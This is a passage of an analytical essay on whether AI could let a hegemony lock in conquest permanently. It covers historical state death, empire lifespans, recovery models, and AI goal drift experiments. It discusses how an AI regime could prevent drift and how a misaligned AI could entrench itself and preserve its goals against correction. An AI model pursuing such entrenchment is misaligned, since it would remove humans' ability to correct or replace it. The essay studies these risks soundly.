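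The largest change came after 1945, when violent state death virtually ceased. According to Knowt, the estimated annual risk fell to about 6% of its earlier level. In her book, Fazal attributes much of this decline to an American-backed norm against conquest, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Kuwait shows how the norm could work. Iraq annexed it in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Kuwait recovered because powers stronger than Iraq wanted its independence restored, but under an AI hegemony no power would be stronger than the conqueror.

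The list of states used in Fazal's article leaves out many small or non-European ones. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* adds 100, for a total of 363. There were 134 states in 1816. The number then fell steeply as states conquered, absorbed or merged with each other, reached its lowest point in 1912, and has risen rapidly since 1945. Poland, Korea and the Baltic states all recovered between 1918 and 1991, an unusual period when large empires were breaking up and the number of states was growing. Greece and Bulgaria had recovered from conquest by 1912, but far more states had recently been lost. The three later recoveries may be fairly typical of the twentieth century but not of conquests in general.

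A conquered people that regains control of some land usually does so before anyone recognises it as a state. Lithuania was roughly in this position for the eighteen months after March 1990. Lemke (2025) counts such cases in *How States Die*, which treats as states both recognised ones and "territorial contenders", his term for entities that control a populated territory without formal recognition, such as Somaliland. Political Violence at a Glance's *Territorial Contenders* (2019) describes the data behind this work. The 1,942 yearly observations record, among other things, how many troops defended each contender, whether foreign states helped it, and whether it funded itself partly through contraband or ransoms.

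Lemke finds that a state's strength is unrelated to whether it dies, and that states that win conflicts do not last longer. Gleditsch, who reviewed Lemke's book, reports that losing a conflict does raise the risk of state death, and that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered death rates more for contenders than for recognised states. He also questions Lemke's decision to count a contender replacing a government as a state death, since it is then unclear why other regime changes should not count.

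Every state in these data had neighbours or rivals that could hurt it, and the gap between strong and weak states was small compared with the gap that defines AI hegemony. The weak relationship between strength and survival among these states is therefore little evidence that an AI hegemony would fall despite its overwhelming strength.

### Four peoples who did not get their states back

Lists of recognised states also omit many of the peoples who lost most. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, points out that the Correlates of War Project's list, which Fazal revised, covers only the period after 1815 and includes only states with great-power recognition and at least half a million inhabitants. None of the following four would qualify.

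The Old Prussians were a pagan people on the south-eastern Baltic coast who spoke a language related to Lithuanian. The Teutonic Order, a German crusading order, began to conquer them in the 1230s, put down a long rising that started in 1260, and completed the conquest in 1283. German settlers followed. In 1525 the Order's last grand master in Prussia gave up his vows and turned what was left of its territory into a duchy under the king of Poland. When the Order's rule ended, enough people still spoke Old Prussian that the new duke had catechisms printed in it, but nobody tried to found an Old Prussian state. By the early eighteenth century the language had died out, and "Prussian" had come to mean a subject of the German-speaking kingdom of Prussia.

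The Dzungars, western Mongols whose state covered what is now northern Xinjiang, lost everything much faster. The Qing dynasty of China conquered them in 1755, and when some of them rebelled, the emperor ordered his armies to exterminate them. The nineteenth-century Chinese historian Wei Yuan estimated that about four in ten died of smallpox, Qing troops killed three in ten, and two in ten fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. The Qing settled other peoples on the land. When the dynasty fell in 1912, about a century and a half after the conquest, there was no Dzungar nation left to declare independence, though related Mongol groups survive today.

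The kings of Ryukyu ruled Okinawa and the islands around it. A Japanese domain made them its vassals in 1609 but left them on the throne. In 1879 Japan abolished the kingdom and took the last king to Tokyo. Japan ruled both Okinawa and Korea until its defeat in the Second World War. The Allies had promised Korea independence at Cairo, but their communiqué did not mention the Ryukyus. The United States governed the islands until 1972 and then returned them to Japan. By then the main popular movement on the islands wanted to rejoin Japan, partly because people hoped this would reduce the American military presence.

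In Hawaii, a group made up largely of American businessmen overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani in January 1893, with American troops ashore. More than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation in 1897, when there were about 40,000 native Hawaiians. The United States annexed the islands the next year anyway. Disease and immigration had already made the Hawaiians a minority in their own country. The 1959 vote on statehood did not include independence as an option.

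The United States has held Hawaii for 128 years, five years longer than Poland waited for independence. Whether Hawaii will recover is still unknown, because the United States has not fallen. Statisticians call such a case "censored". Counting censored cases as failures would make recovery look rarer than it is. Leaving them out would make it look more common than it is, because the sample would lose rulers that last a long time.

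A list of conquered peoples drawn from memory will contain too many recoveries because of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived. Poles and Estonians write histories of their nations' return, and their governments build museums about it, but no Old Prussians are left to write about their nation's disappearance. The more completely a conquest succeeded, the less likely anyone is to think of it as a case. Adding four failures to three successes doesn't correct this bias or give a recovery rate of three in seven, because the failures were also chosen for how they ended.

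The Old Prussians, the Dzungars and the Ryukyuans did not recover, although each people's conqueror eventually dissolved, fell or lost a war. So the ruler's fall may have been necessary for most recoveries, but it has never been sufficient. It can create an opening, a short period in which the ruling power cannot or will not hold a territory. For recovery to follow, there must still be people there who want a state of their own, and no other power can be in a position to take the territory instead.

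### How long empires last

If recovery depends mainly on the ruler's fall, the lifespans of past empires give some idea of how long a subject people would have had to wait. A regime's hazard rate is the chance per year that it will end, given that it still stands. If the rate is the same at every age, lifespans follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Such a process is called "memoryless" because an empire that has stood for 300 years is as likely to fall in the coming year as one founded yesterday.

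Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found this pattern in 41 empires that existed between about 3000 BC and AD 600, using data that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. The durations reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* range from 30 years for one steppe empire to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran.

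Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. He found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. An exponential curve fitted the data well, with a p-value of 0.71 on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far data differ from a proposed curve. He notes that a high p-value shows only that the data do not clearly conflict with the curve. He also estimated the curve's single parameter from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

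Part of the gap between 220 and 298 years comes from different ways of dating and dividing empires. Arbesman's table gives Rome four centuries and lists Byzantium separately, while Ciliberti treats the two as one state.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, disagree with both about young states. They used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, a co-author, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the sample had 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and that the team checked the result against 291 more from Seshat, a historical databank. The pattern held in both sets, even when they left out dynasties,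 which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes.

A state's risk of collapse rises with age and then levels off, so a few states last far longer than the rest. By contrast, an adult's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, so hardly anyone passes 100, according to a Santa Fe Institute press release, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023). The release also mentions an apparent upper limit of around 300 years for Chinese dynasties over the past two millennia.

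Scheffer and colleagues had a larger sample than Arbesman, whose 41 cases would make a moderate rise in risk hard to detect. Kemp criticises Arbesman's sample for stopping at AD 600 and missing some earlier empires. Ciliberti's result leaves the question open, although his set includes only empires, which may behave differently from states in general. None of the studies finds that an empire becomes safer as it ages. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a ruler's risk to keep shrinking from one term to the next, and these averages show no such decline.

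Size does not seem to have helped states last much longer either. *Cliopatria*, a database of the borders of past states, covers nearly 700 that reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years. Most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

The evidence is mixed on whether a subject people could see the end of an empire coming. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of land, maritime and wartime empires. If that curve is right, an empire's loss of territory gives its subjects some warning. But Ciliberti, who measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered, found that empires lasting less than about three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably, over roughly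 the last fifth of their lives. The Soviet Union fits his description of short-lived empires, since it still had all fifteen of its republics at the start of 1990.

All these figures need careful reading, because the recorded end of an empire may change little for the people it rules. Kemp explains that MOROS, the dataset he built for this research, follows the dates historians commonly use, and that an "end" may be a general collapse or only a coup that installed a new dynasty, which usually kept its predecessor's subjects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge offers a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. The figures also miss cases where a state gave up a conquered territory but survived, as Britain did with India in 1947 and France did with Algeria in 1962.

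With these reservations, one can estimate how likely Poland's three rulers were to fall during its 123-year wait. Suppose, as an illustration, that empires last 220 years on average and that their hazard rate is constant. The chance that one of them ends within 123 years is then 1 − e^(−123/220), or 43%. (In Arbesman's table, 19 of the 41 empires, or 46%, lasted less than 123 years.) If the fates of Poland's three rulers had been independent, the chance of all three ending in that time would have been 0.43 cubed, or about 8%. With Ciliberti's longer mean of 298 years, it would have been about 4%.

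Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought in the same war, and it brought down all three, so their fates were not independent. Shocks that hit several rulers at once make it much more likely than the 8% suggests that all of them will fall together. But the same dependence could have worked against Poland, since the three powers cooperated to suppress it for most of the nineteenth century.

The disagreement about ageing matters more for short waits. Suppose instead that the hazard rate rises linearly from zero over an empire's first 200 years and then stays constant, with the mean lifespan still 220 years. A new empire's chance of ending within 123 years then falls from 43% to 25%, and its chance of ending within 35 years, the length of Korea's wait, falls from 15% to about 2%. If young empires are this safe, a newly conquered people would usually have to wait through the years in which it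 remembers independence best.

### When the people's time runs out before the ruler's

Waiting for a conqueror to fall helps a conquered people only if they can still recover when it does. A simple model, again *only an illustration*, compares two risks. Each year, the conqueror's rule ends with probability *h*, its hazard rate, and the people lose the ability to recover with probability *e*, for example because too few of them are left or because they have come to think of themselves as part of the ruling nation. The model assumes that both rates are constant and that neither affects the other. The people recover if the conqueror's rule ends before they lose the ability to do so.

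If the ruler falls at rate *h* and the people lose the ability to recover at rate *e*, the chance that neither has happened after *t* years is exp(−(*h*+*e*)*t*). Multiplying this by *h* and adding up over all future years gives a total chance of recovery of *h*/(*h*+*e*).

If rulers last 220 years on average and peoples keep the ability to recover for 300, then *h* is 1/220, *e* is 1/300, and the chance of recovery is 58%. If *h* is a hundred times smaller, so that the ruler lasts 22,000 years on average, the chance falls to 1.3%. That ruler is still certain to fall eventually, but it will almost never fall in time for the people it conquered to recover. The table gives the chance of recovery for other combinations.

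| Ruler's mean lifespan | People able to recover for 30 years on average | For 300 years | For 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| 2,200 years | 1.3% | 12% | 58% |
| 22,000 years | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12% |

Only the ratio between the two lifespans matters, so the same numbers recur along the diagonals. A people could offset a tenfold increase in how long its ruler stays in power by preserving itself for ten times as long.

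The figure of 300 years is an assumption, because nobody has measured *e*, which has clearly varied widely. Old Prussian survived for more than four centuries after the conquest, although the Prussians had probably lost any real chance of a state long before the last speaker died. The Dzungars lost that chance within a few years, while the Poles were still able to found a state after 123 years.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that neither rate affects the other. Rulers can raise *e* on purpose, as Japan tried to do in Korea after 1937 and the Qing did in Dzungaria. A ruler that expects to stay has more reason to try and more time to succeed, so a low *h* may well lead to a high *e*. The chance of recovery would then be lower than the formula gives when the two rates are treated separately.

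The model also treats every fall of a conqueror as a recovery, but the Ryukyuans did not regain self-rule when their conqueror fell. Suppose that only half of all falls lead to self-rule and that each of the others brings in a new ruler with the same prospects as the old. The effective rate is then *h*/2, and the chance of recovery drops from 58% to 41%. The Baltic peoples went through something like this when Germany replaced the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Soviet Union replaced Germany in 1944. A rising hazard rate makes less difference. With the 200-year rise used above and the same means, the chance of recovery is about 53%.

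The historical data do not support a hazard rate a hundred times lower than that of past empires. The figure represents the claim that AI could remove most of the decay, succession crises and rivals that used to end regimes. Even a weaker version of that claim would leave the conquered unlikely to recover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss institutions that could last for millions of years, but a people that can hold out for an average of 300 years would have only a 12% chance of outlasting a ruler whose reign averages 2,200.

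## Would an AI hegemony decay from within?

An empire decays when it gradually loses control of its territory without anyone defeating it. Its officials begin to serve themselves, its rule costs more to maintain, and later generations lose interest in what the founders wanted.

The Janissaries, the elite infantry of the Ottoman sultans, began as slave soldiers who could not marry or take up a trade, so that they would depend entirely on the sultan. By the seventeenth century they had families and businesses and were enrolling their sons in the corps. In 1622 they deposed and killed Osman II, who was reportedly planning to replace them, and no sultan managed to abolish the corps until 1826.

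In *Imperial Ends* (2001), the political scientist Alexander Motyl traces decay to how empires are organised. He compares an empire to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim, because the provinces deal with one another mainly through the capital. The capital therefore needs accurate reports from every province, but the officials who supply them may want to hide failures or keep revenue for themselves.

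In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and rules, and that each addition tends to achieve less than the one before. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder, but afterwards the empire had to support its garrisons and administrators from ordinary harvests. Emperors covered part of the shortfall by putting less silver in the coinage. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus but only a few per cent silver by about AD 270.

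Decay alone seldom freed a conquered people. More often, it weakened the ruling state until it fell to a war or crisis it could have survived earlier. This fits Scheffer and colleagues' finding that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries.

### Loyal officials and cheaper control

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a ruler today can delegate only to humans, whose goals differ from the ruler's. If AI systems that shared the regime's goal replaced all its soldiers, clerks and police, the regime would have no officials trying to enrich themselves or find posts for their sons. The AI systems would also report honestly from the provinces, which would remove much of the problem that Motyl describes.

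Control might also become cheaper over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case of assigning one AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Doing so for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world economy produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about $7 trillion a year, and they think a regime could manage with far less surveillance.

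Tainter's argument might still apply to the regime's checks on its own AI systems, because those checks are another layer of administration. Nobody knows how fast the resources they require would grow.

### How a regime could keep its goal

Even if officials were honest and cheap to employ, their goals would still need to stay the same for 500 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways to ensure this, beginning with digital error correction.

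Suppose a regime keeps several copies of a file, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between one check and the next. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.001%. After each check, the regime replaces the bad copies. Modern error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less storage. The regime can protect computation in the same way by having several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. A computation of *w* steps then takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is enormous.

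A stored AGI could hold much more than a written constitution, and it could answer questions about new cases. People still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about dilemmas those authors never considered.

Error correction cannot prevent goal drift, however, because drift does not require an error. Error correction ensures that a system stores its data and runs its program correctly, but a system that governs also has to learn, and learning changes it. An AI system that keeps order in a province might learn, after handling thousands of strikes, that most end peacefully if left alone, and stop counting them as disorder. Another system, with different experiences, might come to count any gathering as disorder. Both systems would have intact memories and have made every calculation correctly, but they would now pursue something their makers did not intend.

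How likely this is depends on how AI systems hold their goals. If the goal were a separate component, such as a formula for scoring outcomes, a system could learn new facts without changing it, and error correction would be mostly enough to preserve it. Even then, the formula would have to refer to concepts like "citizen" or "harm", and the system's understanding of those could change. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AGI does the same, almost any experience might shift its goals a little.

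The simplest remedy is to reset a system to a tested state after each job, so it never gathers enough experience to drift far. This works for short, repetitive tasks, but work such as scientific research needs longer experience. There, the regime could have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. For example, an AI researcher might spend years on a problem while copies with much less time on it approved or rejected each new design. The supervisors would not understand everything they saw, but they might still be able to stop anything catastrophic.

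For the hardest decisions, the regime could revive the original system and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The revived system would not have drifted, but one stored in 2040 and revived in 3040 would first have to learn a thousand years of history, and whoever chose its reading could influence the verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest reviving many copies, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. If the verdict depends on the order, the regime has reason to suspect drift.

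A majority vote among copies would also remove drift that is effectively random, but not drift that affects every copy in the same way. If each of five judges has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority will go wrong together in about one case in 100,000. But if a persuasive argument has a 1% chance of misleading all five at once, the majority will go wrong in one case in 100, and adding judges will not help.

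All these methods depend on testing. A disloyal system might behave well in every situation its testers can produce and badly in one they can't, such as a very long series of events. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that tools for reading a system's internal workings would reveal such disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that a regime could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They know of no convincing argument that complete stability is impossible, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

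A misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve its goals, because copying and reviving a system works whether or not anyone intended those goals. It would still need to understand itself well enough to check its copies.

Goal drift would not necessarily free anyone either. Self-serving officials weakened empires by taking money and effort that the ruler needed. But an AI hegemony whose goals had shifted might be just as efficient as before, and might treat its subjects better or worse. It would lose control only if the drift made it careless about keeping power, or made its copies disagree so badly that they fought each other.

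### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have measured goal drift in agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news articles and emails in favour of the opposite goal of maximising profit, but none that contained an order to change. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 to 1.

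After 30 simulated quarters, models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the model's only goal.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all of its old shares.

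To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier actions with meaningless sentences. This tended to cause the most disruption in the models that had been most prone to drift in the original test. The result only weakly suggests that models copy the pattern of their past actions. If they do, the drift came from models working normally on their own past behaviour, and error correction would not prevent it.

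In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted but the newer models showed almost no drift. The newer models were then given the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and took over the fund from there. Several continued to drift, and others identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and in a harder version only GPT-5.1 did. Most models recovered in a second simulation, set in an emergency room, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

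This is a problem for the plan to supervise experienced systems with fresh ones, because a supervisor has to read the record of the system it supervises. In these experiments, the record alone was sometimes enough to pass on the drift. But the models were continuing from that record, and a supervisor told to look for faults in it might do better.

Incomplete resets can also fail. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a written description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The agent stored memories while using the second description. Tallam then restored the first description but kept the memories. The agent's decisiveness score had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and it fell only to 5.4 after this partial reset, so about two-thirds of the change survived. The exact fraction means little, because the experiment used five tasks and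 one family of models, with another model as the judge. A regime could also erase the memories, but it would then lose what the agent had learned.

An AI agent's memories can affect decisions that they have nothing to do with. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then set tasks in which those preferences should not have mattered. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Neither warnings in the instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories completely solved the problem.

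A revived judge would have to read and debate before it could reach a verdict, and both activities can change a model's stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety questions shifted by 54.7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. The two models had disagreed on the safety questions from the start, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for settled questions. Grok 4's political positions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. When models did their own research, the shifts were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%.

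It is also unclear what the regime would be preserving, since a model's preferences can vary with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as preventing a death or receiving a sum of money, both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair.

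When writing a school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts. These differences are not drift, since nothing changed over time, and the models may only have been guessing what each kind of reader wanted. But a regime that wanted to restore a system's original values would first have to decide which context revealed them.

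A vote among AI systems may not reflect the values the regime started with, even when individual systems barely drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations among characters with assigned values. On a strict measure, the values of only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B drifted, but the distribution of values across the whole population was still distorted.

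These experiments show that a system can process its experience correctly and still end up acting differently. They provide much less evidence about whether a far more capable system could prevent this. Nearly all the goals came from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues did not test goals that a model had acquired in training. The tasks lasted dozens of steps, during which the text in front of the model changed, but the model itself learned nothing permanent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, so nobody has yet been able to study an agent that learned for years.

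The improvement between the two fund experiments is some evidence for the optimists about stability, but establishing stability would take a very long record. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs therefore give an upper limit of about 1.2% per run. Showing in the same way that a system's chance of drifting is below 0.01% a year would take about 30,000 system-years without drift. A regime could accumulate these quickly by running thousands of copies at once, but short runs would not reveal a problem that appears only after centuries.

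### Competition and the cost of standing still

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky picked lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks technology could remove most of what made past societies change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, and governments' limited ability to see what was going on. He is less sure that it would remove competition between societies, because governments in a world of digital minds could still attack and threaten each other.

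Karnofsky takes this point from a critique on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. The critique describes a future in which competition never ends and the population grows until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive. Karnofsky replies that competition might end if one power gained a large enough lead, if the great powers divided space among themselves, or if territory in space proved easier to defend than to attack. He adds that endless competition could be predictable in its own way, since the most ambitious and aggressive would tend to take over.

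An AI hegemony would have no rival of similar strength on Earth, so this kind of decay would require competition from inside. Such competition could arise if several AI systems ruled together and one began to give its own growth slightly more priority than the others did. It would acquire more chips and make more copies of itself, and its copies would do the same. Selection requires the copies to differ in ways that help some of them spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect error correction and resets to leave very little variation, and supervisors to notice any fault that was spreading. The regime would have to catch such a system before it was strong enough to resist, and nobody has shown how reliably it could do so.

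A regime that feared drift above all could stop learning. It might begin by keeping its systems away from arguments that had caused trouble, then halt philosophy, and finally technological progress, for its subjects as well as itself. With nothing new to judge, its systems would have little reason to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the regime would give up economic growth, and perhaps the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Those losses would not help a conquered people waiting for the regime to fall.

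The greater danger for such a regime is meeting something it does not understand. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely gave up guns for a time. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government hurried to rearm. Isolation had been safe only as long as nobody better armed arrived. A worldwide hegemony might never face a better-armed outsider, but it would have made itself worse at dealing with any other surprise.

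### How low the risk would have to be

For a regime with a constant hazard rate *h* to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, e^(−1,000*h*) must equal 0.9, so *h* must be about 0.0105% a year. An empire with an average lifespan of 220 years has a hazard rate of about 0.45% a year, about 43 times higher, and only a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The 0.0105% annual limit also applies to the combined risk from everything that could end the regime. If decay, succession crises, outside shocks and changes of policy were equally likely to end it, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.003% a year. A people that remained able to recover for an average of 300 years would have only about a 3% chance of outlasting a regime with a total annual risk of 0.0105%.

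MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires only that the risk keep falling, not that it start this low. He attaches no probabilities to his stages, which last 10, 20, 40 years and so on. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first stage and halves in each later one, the chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …, or about 81%.

| Years since taking power | Chance of losing power in this stage | Average hazard rate per year | Chance of still ruling at the end |
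|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10% | 1.05% | 90% |
| 10–30 | 5% | 0.26% | 85.5% |
| 30–70 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 83.4% |
| 70–150 | 1.25% | 0.016% | 82.3% |
| 150–310 | 0.625% | 0.004% | 81.8% |

The hazard rate falls by about three-quarters from one stage to the next, because each stage carries half the risk of the one before and lasts twice as long. If the regime ever falls, it will therefore probably fall early. More than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years and more than three-quarters in the first thirty. A people that remains able to recover for 300 years on average would have about a 17% chance of recovering, compared with 58% under an empire that lasts 220 years on average. Almost all of that 17% comes from the first 70 years.

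These numbers are correct only if the risk keeps halving. The regime in the example uses each stage to learn how to make the next one safer, so a regime that stopped learning in order to prevent drift would lose this source of safety. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) repeats the example, and a reader, Jacob Watts, commented that the example seems to hold the rulers' motives constant. If their goals drift, they may stop trying to secure their power.

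Some risks may also be impossible to reduce below a certain level. Suppose the regime follows the path in the table but also faces a constant 0.01% chance each year of drift that it cannot detect and that would make it lose power. It would then have about a 74% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 30% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

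## Would an AI hegemony have succession crises?

A regime with loyal officials and stable goals would still have to survive a change of ruler. Alexander the Great died in 323 BC without an adult heir, and his generals fought over his empire for decades. Their wars broke it up, but most of the peoples he had conquered remained under Macedonian rulers. Ptolemy, one of the generals, took Egypt, and his family ruled it for almost three centuries.

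A succession can help a conquered people. The rivals may weaken each other until none of them can hold the provinces, or the winner may be milder than the old ruler.

### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes softened

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have not lasted in large part because their leaders had milder successors. He argued this in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, and in extracts published earlier on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Hitler's regime had no succession, because it lost a world war within 13 years.

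Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands power to a successor who still believes in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. Those future leaders then see how much better people live abroad, and some lose faith.

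A technology that solved succession, for example by greatly extending leaders' lives, would remove the dilemma. So would a world government, because the heirs would have no foreign country to compare with their own. Caplan therefore warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes might create something worse.

His history is open to question. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), a discussion of his book on the Soviet and Chinese successions, Joseph Torigian argues that Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won through personal prestige, damaging information about their rivals, and control of the army and the police, not because their colleagues preferred reform. A hardliner with the same advantages might have won instead. Caplan seems to accept something like this for China. In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary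 Part 6*, he calls the country "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng and not a second Maoist fanatic. So a leader's death gives a regime a chance to soften, but some regimes will not take it. North Korea has had two successions since 1994 without softening much.

### What the 5% and the "below 1%" refer to

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. An earlier version of an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours described this as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism". That phrase overstates Caplan's estimate, which includes regimes that eventually fall, such as one that lasts 1,100 years.

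The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, also quotes the estimates he gave for particular circumstances. If the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, his estimate drops to 0.1%. This is almost true by definition, because a world government can hardly emerge while there are as many countries as before. If the number falls to one, his estimate rises to 25%, which still leaves a 75% chance that no totalitarian government would last a thousand years. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his overall estimate to 3% if parents could use it freely, and raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation. He does not mention AI in any of these estimates.

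80,000 Hours gives a much lower figure, about 0.3% over roughly the next century, which it gets by multiplying three guesses. It assigns a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, will make it possible to entrench a regime indefinitely, a 25% chance that some leader or group will then try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The estimate includes regimes that dominate only a substantial part of the world.

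The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's covers ten times as long. Spread evenly over ten centuries, its 5% would be about 0.5% per century. There is no good reason to assume an even spread, though, because if AI is what makes such a regime possible, most of the risk may come soon after people build AI.

Neither figure is precise. If an attempt were ten times as likely to succeed as 80,000 Hours estimates, the result would be 3%. David Althaus, who has written about the dangers of malevolent rulers, reported in *David Althaus's Shortform* that the article gave about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely. The current calculation is about 90 times higher. The estimates could differ because the event Althaus describes is narrower, or because 80,000 Hours has revised the article in response to feedback. Althaus thinks the chance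 of a totalitarian regime controlling a significant part of humanity's future is considerably higher.

Both estimates are for regimes that humans create. Neither covers rule by a misaligned AI, which could begin without any human wanting to be a dictator.

### How dangerous is a change of ruler?

Kings with a clear order of succession kept their thrones longer. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) used data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 to study how rulers dealt with two problems. If a ruler has no heir, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal in his old age, since nobody can promise to reward them after he dies. But an heir, once named, gains from the ruler's death and may try to hasten it, which political scientists call the "crown-prince problem".

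Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduces both problems because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Under agnatic seniority, the ruler's next brother inherits. The successor is also known, but he is often nearly as old as the king and so has less time to wait. Election avoids having a crown prince who might seize the throne early, but it leaves the succession uncertain.

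| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share whom domestic rivals overthrew | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

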